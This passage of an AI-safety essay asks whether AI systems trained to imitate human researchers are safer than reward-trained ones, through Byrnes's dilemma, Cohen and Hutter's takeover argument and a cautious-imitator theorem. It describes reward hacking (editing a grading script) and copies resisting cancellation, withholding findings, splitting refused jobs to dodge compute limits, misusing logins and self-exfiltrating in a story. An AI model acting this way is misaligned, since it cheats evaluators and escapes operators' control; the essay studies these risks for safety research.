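Byrnes bases a dilemma on that decision in the February essay. An AI that invents new scientific paradigms can't be choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the system copies skilled people, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them, which he calls consequentialism.

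Byrnes argues that if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human data, and another kind of AI will eventually overtake them. He also argues that any method for taking them far beyond that data would have to draw on consequentialism. He thinks they are more likely to be overtaken. In both cases, the most capable AI would not owe its abilities to imitation, and he expects it to be ruthless unless someone solves open technical problems.

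To support this, he imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity has already done something similar, developing writing, science and industry without training data from outside. To do the same, the models would have to store whole new fields of knowledge. Byrnes thinks these would be too complex to use from the context window, so the weights would have to change. Something would then have to select the ideas that go into the weights. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, errors would build up until the process broke down, so the selection has to depend on consequences. Over the centuries, more of the knowledge in the weights would come from this selection and less from human text, and any niceness the models had copied from people would fade.

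One commenter replied that this describes bad imitation. The commenter argued that people in the box would make progress, so accurate copies of them would too, and the copies would also have human social instincts. Byrnes answered that language models copy what people know at a given moment but lack the process by which people learn. Wyeth's kind of imitator therefore remains a possible exception to the dilemma, if anyone can build one.

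Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that a model's good character would survive. Developers could continue character training throughout, so that it always made up some share of the updates, and the model could check new ideas against its existing values. The commenter also pointed out that people learn from surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of consequentialism. The dilemma omits this possibility. A model that predicts a measurement incorrectly can learn from the error without any reward for success. Prediction errors could therefore keep its beliefs consistent with the evidence, although something would still have to decide which experiments to run.

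The box is also a harder test than most developers need to pass. A laboratory using imitators for research could review their work every day, and its scientists could choose what went into the next round of training. Progress would be slower than in a box that ran by itself, but people would supply the judgement the models lacked.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the discussion of his March argument, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 groups of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve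 even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives, so probably no fast algorithm can do it.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a recursive construction unlike the codes she knew from the field. More proofs followed. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, resolving an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

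Whether any of this counts in favour of imitation depends on how the developers trained the models, which OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not describe. The announcement attributes the October results to an internal frontier model and puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems.

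The best clue to how OpenAI trained the October model comes from an earlier model, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When Scientific American asked how OpenAI had trained that earlier model, the researcher Alexander Wei described reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that Wei credited the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have dropped a method that worked so well, so the October model almost certainly learned from rewards too, and its proofs can't show that imitation is enough. Pretraining on human mathematics must also have contributed a great deal, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much. Byrnes himself argued in February that language models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining.

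Records of human research may also have contributed. In September, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, after its agents had worked for about 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems and putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account of asking whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not say whether it had trained on the sessions. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no proof that it did. Sessions like these would be unusually high-quality records of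 research, including false starts and unpublished drafts.

The proofs are better evidence about learning without weight changes. OpenAI has not reported any updates to the model's weights during the runs, so the model apparently invented a construction and used it throughout a long proof with its weights fixed. That counts against the view that language models can work only with concepts already in their weights.

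How people then read the proof may be even stronger evidence. Moshkovitz could not follow the paper without AI help. She asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the main properties of the new noise test, and it gave reasonable ones by combining claims from across the paper. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. OpenAI was already using Astra in early September, and the paper is dated September 23, so Astra had probably not seen the construction in training. It handled a new concept from its context window, much as Byrnes's model would have to handle linear algebra.

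It was a much easier case, though. The construction is one new object in a field the models had already learned well, whereas all of linear algebra would have been new. Mathematics also has proof checkers, which can verify whether a proof is correct, and most research has no equivalent. Byrnes had raised this in the spring about an earlier AI system for mathematics, noting that people did mathematics for centuries without such software. And three hours of thinking, or even 88, is much less than months. A harder test would be whether a model with fixed weights could build a whole theory on constructions like this one, with each result depending on the last and no people choosing which ideas to keep.

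Rewards probably played a role in these systems, which also puts them closer to the second half of Byrnes's dilemma, in which language models go beyond human work because something selects for results. No system trained only by imitation has produced anything comparable.

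## Why a good copy of a human might be a weaker agent

Suppose developers overcome these obstacles and build an imitator that does research about as well as the people it copied. The argument for preferring it to an equally skilled system trained with rewards starts from a difference in what the two training methods penalize.

### Likeness as the target

Cloning trains a model away from plans that no researcher would carry out, however well they would have worked. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of editing the script that grades its experiment. The edit always earns a reward of 1, and honest attempts earn 0.2 on average. By the calculation behind the earlier table of pushes, the outcome reward raises the model's score for the edit by about 0.0008, while cloning on honest traces lowers it by 0.001. With more cloning, the edit keeps getting rarer. Under the reward, each push makes the model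 try the edit more often, which strengthens the next push, and the edit becomes the model's usual choice if nobody intervenes.

Cloning also gives a model no direct reason to look for shortcuts, because the model never learns which attempts scored well. It can still pick up shortcuts that people take, such as trying analyses until one looks significant, about as often as they appear in the traces. It can also compare plans, as researchers do, but training doesn't reward it for finding a plan that no researcher would have considered, so its search should stay closer to normal human practice.

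The other part of the argument is that people's aims are mostly limited in time and ambition. A researcher wants a result before a conference deadline, asks for more computing time, accepts a refusal, and changes topic when the grant ends. Some people devote decades to one problem, but few treat everything else as a means of solving it. A good copy should have the same limits, whereas a system trained on outcomes has them only if its reward or environment imposes them.

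Cloning removes strange behaviour less thoroughly than this suggests. Training discourages an action in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so the pressure weakens as the action becomes rare. Once the probability of editing the script falls to 0.1%, eliminating the edit would lower the loss by only 0.001 per decision. If the model stopped improving there and chose each action with its learned probability, it would edit the script at least once in 18% of projects with 200 decisions. Running the model at a low temperature would prevent most of these cases, but not those in which an unfamiliar situation leads it to rate a bad action as the most likely.

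### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, apply this reasoning to human extinction. They consider a sufficiently advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people, and their basic argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
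3. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such a system is very unlikely to take control and let humanity die out. They argue that anyone who expects otherwise has to explain, step by step, how training for "indistinguishability from humans" could produce that outcome. They also answer six such explanations, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals.

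Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible. A very capable reinforcement learner could infer what its developers really wanted, but it chooses actions to maximise reward, so this knowledge needn't change what it does. An imitator's training uses the same knowledge directly, because predicting a person well requires knowing how that person would act. Greater ability should therefore make an imitator more faithful, whereas it makes a planner better at exploiting any flaw in its reward.

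Imitators also plan differently from long-term planners. Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". The surest way to achieve a goal might be to seize control of everything that could interfere with it, but even people thorough enough to spend hours on the wording of a paper do nothing like that. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planners without putting the same burden on imitators.

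The fourth premise is the hardest to apply to existing systems because it is about an imitator that copies people well in every situation, and cloned models can behave badly in situations their demonstrators never encountered. The conclusion is also narrower than the claim that imitators are weaker agents. An imitator could hide a failed experiment or resist handing over its project without coming close to causing human extinction, and the argument doesn't establish how often it would.

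### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely when the imitator takes over. Unlike earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't assume that the learner can restart in a fresh copy of its environment. It also allows the demonstrator to act at random and change over time.

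The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight, which is its probability before any data. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those above it. The constant α is small, and a smaller α means that the imitator takes more models seriously. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it:

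$$\pi_i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, Π_α is the set of leading models, and π_i(*a* | *h*) is the chance that the imitator takes action *a* by itself. When the models disagree, these chances add up to less than 1. The remainder, θ(*h*), is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

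For example, suppose three leading models of a researcher have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third wrongly predicts that the researcher might edit the grading script.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Imitator that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the ablation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Test a second dataset | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Train for longer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
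| Edit the grading script | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ask the researcher | | | | | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the models' predictions and would edit the script 4% of the time. The cautious imitator never edits it on its own, because two of the models give that action zero probability. It asks the researcher 20% of the time.

This works because the lowest probability that the leading models give an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's real probability, π_d(*a* | *h*), as long as the true model is among them. When the imitator asks, which happens with probability θ, the demonstrator chooses the action with that same real probability. The total chance of any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) π_d(*a* | *h*). If the chance of asking never exceeded 1% during a project of 200 decisions, no event could be more than about 7 times (1.01²⁰⁰) as likely as it would be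 with the researcher in charge.

The full theorem also covers the early period, when the imitator knows nothing and asks often. Let *p* be the probability that a bad event happens within *t* steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. With the imitator acting, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays among the leading ones is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

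where |*A*| is the number of available actions and *w* is the prior weight of the true model. The true model ever drops out of the leading set with probability at most α/*w*. The imitator also asks less and less often: if one cubes its chance of asking at every step and adds up the results over unlimited time, the expected total is at most *s*.

The bound approaches zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. With ten possible actions, 200 decisions, a prior weight of one half and α at 0.005, the bound falls below 1 only when *p* is smaller than about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰. So the theorem proves that this kind of safety is possible in principle, but it doesn't give developers a useful number. Cohen and colleagues regret how strongly their results depend on α and don't know whether better results exist.

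Their simulation did far better than the bound. The demonstrator picked restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, and a client would leave once the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of requests, and no client left. At that rate, a research project of 200 decisions would need eight answers from an expert, which would cost $800 at the earlier estimate of $100 each. Real research would surely need more, since in the simulation restaurant preferences never changed and the true model was always among those the imitator considered.

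### What language-model training lacks

The theorem rests on five conditions, and ordinary training of language models meets none of them reliably.

| Condition | Language models |
|---|---|
| The true demonstrator is one of the models considered | Not met, since a network can only approximate a person |
| The learner weighs many models and uses the lowest probability | Not met, since training produces one set of weights |
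| The demonstrator is always on call, and the learner learns from each answer | Not met, since a model normally acts alone with fixed weights |
| α is well below the prior weight of the true model | No equivalent, since neither number exists |
| The world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it | Depends on how people use the model |

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition is often unrealistic. They suggest, but haven't proved, that if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either. An approximation of a researcher would have to include how the researcher learns over months, which Byrnes thinks no practical imitator can capture. The last condition would fail if colleagues checked an AI's results more carefully than a person's, though the extra checking would probably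 make the project safer.

Christiano raised two further problems in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the theorem. The first was that the imitator may need answers to too many questions. If each wrong model fails at a different decision, it may need an answer for each of those decisions, and the prior weight of an accurate model of a person could be astronomically small. Cohen agreed about the worst case but considered it unrealistic, because most wrong models would soon make a false prediction and drop out. The second was that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most likely model, and running many models at once could multiply the computation needed for every decision.

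Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain that more data alone wouldn't solve the problem for an ordinary predictor, because new kinds of situations keep arising. In each one, a sensible predictor must assign some probability to acts the demonstrator would never commit, because it lacks the information to rule them out. It should be especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe. They recommend the imitator that asks for help, but note that nobody knows a practical way to approximate it and that no leading language model is trained this way. They think a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, though they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

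The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a model fine-tuned on research traces. There is only the weaker assurance that training pushed the model towards human behaviour in the situations the traces covered.

### Nobody has had the chance

Matthew Barnett raised the main objection to Cohen and Hutter's first premise on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, after Vasco Grilo shared the paper there in April 2024. Barnett agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but found the argument weak. He thought Cohen and Hutter had overlooked the difference between being unable to take control of humanity and not wanting to. Nobody has taken control because nobody has been able to, he argued, so the fact that it hasn't happened is very weak evidence of what people would do if they could.

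One of Grilo's replies was diminishing returns. Someone who receives $10 million will probably invest it and live well, without taking great risks to reach the $10 trillion that might help them control the world. Another was that people gain power gradually, so a faithful imitator would recognise a sudden leap in power as unlike human behaviour. Grilo also expected many imitators to share the economy, which would make it hard for any one of them to dominate. Finally, Grilo argued that most people would not want human extinction even if they had total control, partly because people who seek power want others to praise them.

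Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably share people's diminishing returns and avoid very large risks. He rejected the reply about gradual power, arguing that people gain power slowly, and nobody has ruled the world, because they can't gain power faster. He also thought that many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it, and he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would.

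Barnett is right about the first premise. Plenty of people have sought as much power as they could get, so the absence of a world ruler is poor evidence of restraint. The second premise is stronger because it concerns what people want, and Barnett is fairly confident that most people wouldn't choose extinction. But it doesn't rule out tyranny. As Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion, it also depends on who is copied, because some extremists want mass death. A developer who chooses which scientists to record can exclude the obvious cases.

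Part of the reply about gradual power still holds after Barnett's answer. An imitator would have to reach total control through a series of decisions, and at each one it is supposed to do what a person with the power it has at that point would do. In the early decisions, for which there is plenty of data, most people do ordinary things. But running many copies weakens this protection. Suppose one person in ten would seize a certain opportunity, and a clone reproduces this frequency. If 50 copies each got the opportunity independently, the chance that at least one would take it is over 99%. A low sampling temperature would favour the restraint of the other nine, as long as the model had correctly learned that they were the majority.

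Diminishing returns are the strongest argument for weaker agency, since both sides accept them and they support the claim directly. A system that wants only somewhat more of what it has will take fewer risks to get it. But diminishing returns don't limit how much it would accept if the risk were small.

### Human-like or just not very capable

Barnett expected imitators to be safe because they probably won't become powerful enough to take over. This differs from the claim that they have human-like motives, though people often merge the two. Running an imitator faster or in larger numbers makes it more capable but leaves its motives the same, and further training can give it different motives even if it stays as weak as before. Barnett thought relying only on weakness was unwise in the long run, and pointed out that a developer can make almost any AI safe by limiting what it can do.

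Human-like motives might not be necessary for safety either. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. A developer who shows that an imitator is more human-like than a system trained with rewards still has to show that the imitator is safer.

For an imitator that works only on research, the claim about human-like motives is strongest in everyday situations. Good traces would show researchers accepting a refusal, abandoning a weak idea or handing a project to a colleague, but would seldom show anyone who could escape supervision. For example, if software enforces a strict quota on a computing cluster, no trace will show a researcher exceeding it, whether researchers respect the quota or would take more if they could. An imitator with administrator access could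 generalise either way. Recording people who had that access and still kept to their quotas would help to distinguish the two possibilities, and the data would answer a small part of Barnett's objection.

Traces also leave out much of what keeps researchers' ambitions modest, including tiredness, family and the fear of losing a job. A log shows that someone stopped work at six o'clock but not why. Even if the imitator learns to stop when a researcher would, developers remove that limit if they automatically restart it whenever it stops.

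The claim about limited capability is harder to apply to research. Keeping an imitator away from money, the open internet and other people's computers isn't an advantage of copying, because developers can restrict a system trained with rewards in the same way. There is little reason to build an imitator that is safe only because it does research badly, and a thousand fast copies of one that does research well could speed up work on AI itself, including work on the long-term planners that Cohen and Hutter want to restrict. This could happen even if none of the copies sought power, since building such systems is already an ordinary research job.

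## Goals carried over from the scientists who are copied

Scientists have goals, such as getting an experiment to work, publishing before a rival, and winning another grant when the current one ends. A system that copies them well will act on some of these goals too. The argument for weaker agency is consistent with this, since its conclusion is only that the copy will be about as ambitious as the scientists. Whether that is true depends on what the model has to learn to predict them.

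### What a copy can inherit

Suppose a trace shows that a researcher asked for time on a larger computing cluster, was refused, and asked again with a stronger case. An imitator that does the same shows goal-directed behaviour, since it acts as if it wanted the time. It may be repeating a pattern in its data, where second requests often follow refusals. Or it may contain a planning process, a computation that compares actions by their expected results. Such a process needs a goal, and the model might have learned to aim to get the researcher's result, to advance the researcher's career, or to achieve something the researcher never wanted that predicts the same choices.

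These possibilities produce the same observable behavior in familiar situations. In a new situation, a habit may just fail, whereas a planner will look for another way to reach its goal, so it matters much more what that goal is.

In an online discussion, an AI safety researcher proposed imitation learning as a way to build an agent that is not goal-directed. A critic replied that if the person being copied pursues goals, the imitator has to learn the same kind of computation to predict what that person would do in a new situation. The researcher agreed that a copy of people would be about as goal-directed as people are, but thought that an assistant is not committed to a borrowed goal if it switches as soon as the person it is helping takes up another. On this view, such an assistant would gather resources in the ways it had seen the person gather them, but would have no reason to gather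 more for itself or to resist being switched off.

Another participant asked whether this described a network that has finished training or one that keeps learning from the person. The researcher meant the second. A network that has finished training would probably keep pursuing the old goal after the person had dropped it, unless it had also learned how the person decides to change goals. Cloning on a fixed set of traces produces this kind of network, so the researcher's more reassuring description doesn't automatically apply to it.

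One commenter argued in favour of copying that an imitator that becomes more capable should only get better at predicting people as they were, whereas people who become more capable get better at achieving their own aims. The argument assumes the data are enough to determine what those people would do.

### Planning without the planner's limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a model trained to imitate human decisions could become a planner with instrumental goals that the people it imitates never had. If the model is flexible and favours simple explanations, it should learn something close to the process behind those decisions, including planning, but probably not exactly the right process. A person may plan over a limited period, or want only so much of something, and the model may learn to plan without these limits.

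A small example shows how a time limit could get lost. Suppose a researcher can spend a month either running experiments, which adds 1 unit of progress, or obtaining computing power, which adds 0.02 units in every later month. Over the 24 months the researcher cares about, the computing power would add only 0.48 units, so the researcher runs the experiments. A planner with no time limit would obtain the computing power, because its total contribution reaches 1 unit after 50 months and keeps growing.

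Cohen and Hutter take the worry to be that an imitator may learn "do this optimally" because that is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset, and that a model that predicted human choices in most situations and optimal ones in a few special cases would be strangely complicated. People also never plan optimally in the sense of taking over the world to guarantee a result, so the data clearly favour "as a human would". If a small change to the model would explain the data better, they expect an advanced learning algorithm to find it.

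Their reply works for the time limit. Suppose that in each of 3,000 recorded projects, a researcher once passes up an investment like the one above, and a model without a time limit gives that choice a probability of 1%. Each occasion adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the cloning loss, for a total of about 13,800. If the limit could be any whole number of months up to 1,000, specifying it would add about 7, in the same units, to the model's description length. No reasonable preference for simplicity would outweigh that difference and favor the model without a limit.

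Limits on ambition are harder to learn. Suppose researchers stop wanting more processors once they have 1,000, but nobody in the data ever had more than 200. A model of researchers who always want more would fit every trace equally well and be slightly simpler. Training would not favor learning the limit, because it would not reduce the loss. The imitator would look normal until someone gave it access to more than 1,000 processors.

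Cohen and Hutter are therefore answering a stronger claim than Krueger needs, because an imitator that plans like a person with unlimited ambitions would be a problem even if it didn't plan optimally. But a language model is trained on many accounts of people who stopped once they had enough, which give it evidence about limits on ambition that research traces lack. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters, and noted that small errors in the copy may be harmless and that developers could restrict the model to forms that don't plan.

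### What scientists do to keep a project going

Some instrumental goals need no error in the copying, because researchers already have them.

| What researchers do | How it helps them | What a copy might do |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for grants and computing time | They can run more experiments | Keep asking its operators for more resources |
| Defend a project against cancellation | The work continues | Argue against a decision to stop it |
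| Keep a result quiet until the paper is out | They get credit before their rivals | Withhold findings from other teams or from reviewers |
| Recruit students and collaborators | They have more help and more allies | Start further copies or enlist people |

Most of this is legitimate, and an operator may want a research system to do some of it. But many scientists wouldn't hand over their project without complaint, so a laboratory can't assume that a system trained to imitate them would.

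Scientists also cut corners. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports on a national survey that 6,813 academic researchers in the Netherlands completed. The questions on fabrication and falsification used a method that adds chance to the answers, so that a single "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person cheated. For other questionable practices, researchers rated how often they did each from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and ratings of 5 or more count as "often".

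| Conduct over the previous three years | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Fabricated data or results at least once | 4.3% |
| Falsified materials, data or results at least once | 4.2% |
| Did either at least once | 8.3% |
| Often left valid negative studies unpublished | 17.5% |
| Often said too little about a study's flaws | 17.0% |
| Often kept inadequate notes | 14.5% |
| Often cited selectively to support their findings | 14.0% |
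| Often drew conclusions without enough support | 4.0% |
| Often did at least one of 11 questionable things | 51.3% |

The response rate in the survey by Gopalakrishna and colleagues was only about 21% at the institutions where they could calculate it. Other estimates of misconduct and questionable practices are lower. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* (2026) cites three meta-analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and 10% to 13% admitted to other questionable practices. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 4,709 researchers in five countries and found that questionable practices were widespread but not used systematically.

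For imitation, how often researchers commit misconduct matters more than how many of them do. If the 8.3% of Dutch researchers who fabricated or falsified something each did so just once in three years, 10,000 researcher-years of work would contain about 280 cases. If a thousand fast copies did that much work in a year and reproduced this rate, they would produce the same number of cases, though running the model at a low temperature should prevent many of them. People who agree to have their work recorded may also cheat less than others.

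The remaining cases could be hard to recognise in a trace. A code history might show only that someone changed a number or removed some data points, which honest researchers also do to correct errors. An imitator could learn to make such changes when a result is disappointing, without intending to deceive.

The survey also suggests that researchers' honesty depends partly on the risk of getting caught. Researchers who rated reviewers as one standard deviation more likely to detect questionable practices had nearly 40% lower odds of having fabricated or falsified anything. This is only a correlation, but if the risk of detection does affect behaviour, a faithful copy would learn to respond to that risk too, and would behave better in tests it recognised than in unsupervised work.

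Researchers also feel considerable pressure to find funding, which they rated at 4.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors rated it at 5.2. After the analysis took other factors into account, pressure to publish was associated with questionable practices, but funding pressure had almost no association with them. An AI has no career to protect, but it may still do what people do under pressure to publish if it learned from traces that don't mention that pressure.

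### A thousand copies that can't get more compute

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a cloned researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person. All the copies ask for more computing time, and the cluster's administrator refuses. No human researcher has been in this situation, but many have had a request refused. Suppose the traces show the following responses, and each copy independently chooses among them with the same probabilities.

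| Response to a refusal | Share of researchers | Expected number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Make the experiment smaller | 70% | 700 |
| Ask again with a stronger case | 20% | 200 |
| Borrow time from a colleague | 9% | 90 |
| Use a colleague's login without permission | 1% | 10 |

Each of the 1,000 copies behaves like a real researcher, but together they send the administrator 200 appeals at about the same time, and ten accounts are misused. At a low temperature, all the copies would make their experiments smaller, because most of the researchers in the traces did. That is probably what the laboratory wants, but if most of the researchers had asked again instead, the administrator would get 1,000 appeals.

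The copy's speed also matters. If the administrator takes one working day to answer an appeal, the copy could have done ten days' work in that time. If it judges the delay by the work it has had to put off, it may act like a researcher who has heard nothing for two weeks and complain to the head of the department.

So far the copies have only repeated what people did, but a copy that plans could find an option that no single researcher has. For example, if each copy may run small jobs without approval, the copies could together run a large job that was refused by splitting it into 1,000 small ones. This plan isn't far from ordinary behaviour, since researchers sometimes lend each other computing time.

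A copy that aims to finish the experiment will treat the refusal as an obstacle, while one that aims to do what the laboratory wants will learn from it that the laboratory would rather use the computers for something else. The traces give little evidence about which goal the copy has learned, for the same reason that they can't show whether researchers respect an enforced quota.

It is unclear what a perfect imitator should do when it runs as one of a thousand fast copies, since there is no fact about how a particular scientist would behave in that situation. In the online exchange, the researcher who proposed imitation expected a system trained by today's methods to extrapolate unpredictably. If the system came across a new kind of resource, it might acquire it, leave it alone, or burn it to keep others from having it.

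Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that asks the researcher for help. It would do better if its leading models disagreed about what the researcher would do, but the researcher would have to answer from imagination. For computing time, having software enforce one limit on all the copies together would be simpler.

### Which scientist the model simulates

A model trained on thousands of researchers can imitate different ones rather than a single average of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play many characters. Given a conversation, it produces a plausible continuation, and so plays a character who fits the conversation so far.

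Early in a conversation, the model could still play many different characters, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the user asks the model to think of an object. The model gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

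The history *h*ₜ would therefore determine which kind of scientist a research imitator simulates. If the project began with careful controls, the most likely continuation is that of a careful scientist. If someone has already quietly dropped inconvenient data, the continuation is more likely to be that of a scientist who does such things. One bad decision could therefore make later ones more likely, even if each demonstrator was consistently careful or consistently careless.

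On this view, only the characters a model plays can have goals. Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because a character's actions have real effects if the model can send email or use a bank account. A model playing someone who fears death could do as much harm as a person who really fears it.

Shanahan and colleagues also ask what such a character would try to protect. A person has one body, but an AI character might try to preserve the servers it runs on, the process that serves all its users, the single conversation, or a saved state from which someone could restart it. Research traces contain few threats to anyone's life and many threats to projects, so a copied scientist might be more likely to protect its project than itself. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models without reinforcement learning, and were unsure how well their description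 would fit models with it.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea for today's AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. Their evidence includes studies in which the internal features that represent a trait in human or fictional characters also affect the Assistant's behaviour. They are unsure how complete the account is.

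An imitator's goals may come partly from outside the research traces. Fine-tuning on the traces might train the model to play a scientist, with the rest of that character drawn from everything about scientists in its pretraining data, including biographies of people who sacrificed everything for a discovery. Recording only modest and cooperative researchers would help, but a few thousand projects can't determine how the character would act in every situation.

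The training data may contain hardly any examples of some useful traits. Marks and colleagues list several that are rare in fiction, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. The thousand copies in the example above would need both. Marks and colleagues recommend writing new examples of AIs with such traits and adding them to the training data. This could work for research imitators too, although the result would no longer be purely a copy of real scientists.

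### When the character is an AI

An imitator might also work out that it isn't a human scientist, and take its idea of how an AI behaves from fiction. Branwen's (2022) short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* imagines how this could go wrong with HQU, a system that has learned to predict text and perform many other tasks. HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns against people to make paperclips. Clippy's circumstances match HQU's, and the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves HQU's predictions.

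In the story, HQU at first gives a probability of about 0.001% to the idea that it is Clippy. But the idea influences its choices, and it then treats those choices as evidence that the idea is true. If Clippy were 1,000 times as likely as a safe AI to hack a computer, a single hack would raise the probability of being Clippy from 0.1% to about 50%. HQU breaks into a badly built website, concludes that it is Clippy, and copies itself out of the laboratory.

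HQU is not a pure imitator, because it also learns from rewards. The Clippy idea influences its behavior despite having such a low probability, largely because the predicted reward for seizing control is enormous. But a pure imitator could also infer who it is from what it does, as HQU does in the story. Ortega and colleagues describe this delusion, which a model would avoid if it treated its actions as interventions.

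Cohen and Hutter call this the "Character Destiny Argument" and give two replies. First, an imitator has no basis for modeling its actions as part of a story about a superintelligence, because people on Earth produced its data. They see an exception only where someone deliberately starts such a story. Second, in that case the model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world, so the character's plan would fail even if the story were written in a document connected to the internet.

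The first reply is less convincing for models that really are AIs working in a laboratory, because their instructions and surroundings may accurately indicate this. Marks and colleagues began a private line of reasoning for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". The researchers prompted this deliberately, so it fits Cohen and Hutter's exception. But they also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make more paperclips. They cite Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

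The second reply is a strong answer to the claim that the story would end in human extinction, but it does less to rule out smaller harms. Many people know how to break into a badly built website, and the method is in the training data. An author who can't plan how to conquer the world can still describe how a character deletes a log or copies files.

This matters most for a project that copies AI safety researchers, whose notes and messages are full of descriptions of AIs that deceive their developers. The model would normally treat these AIs as a subject that researchers write about. If its instructions also say that it is an AI under test, developers would want to check whether it ever acts like the AIs described instead of like the researchers.

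### Picking up conduct from examples

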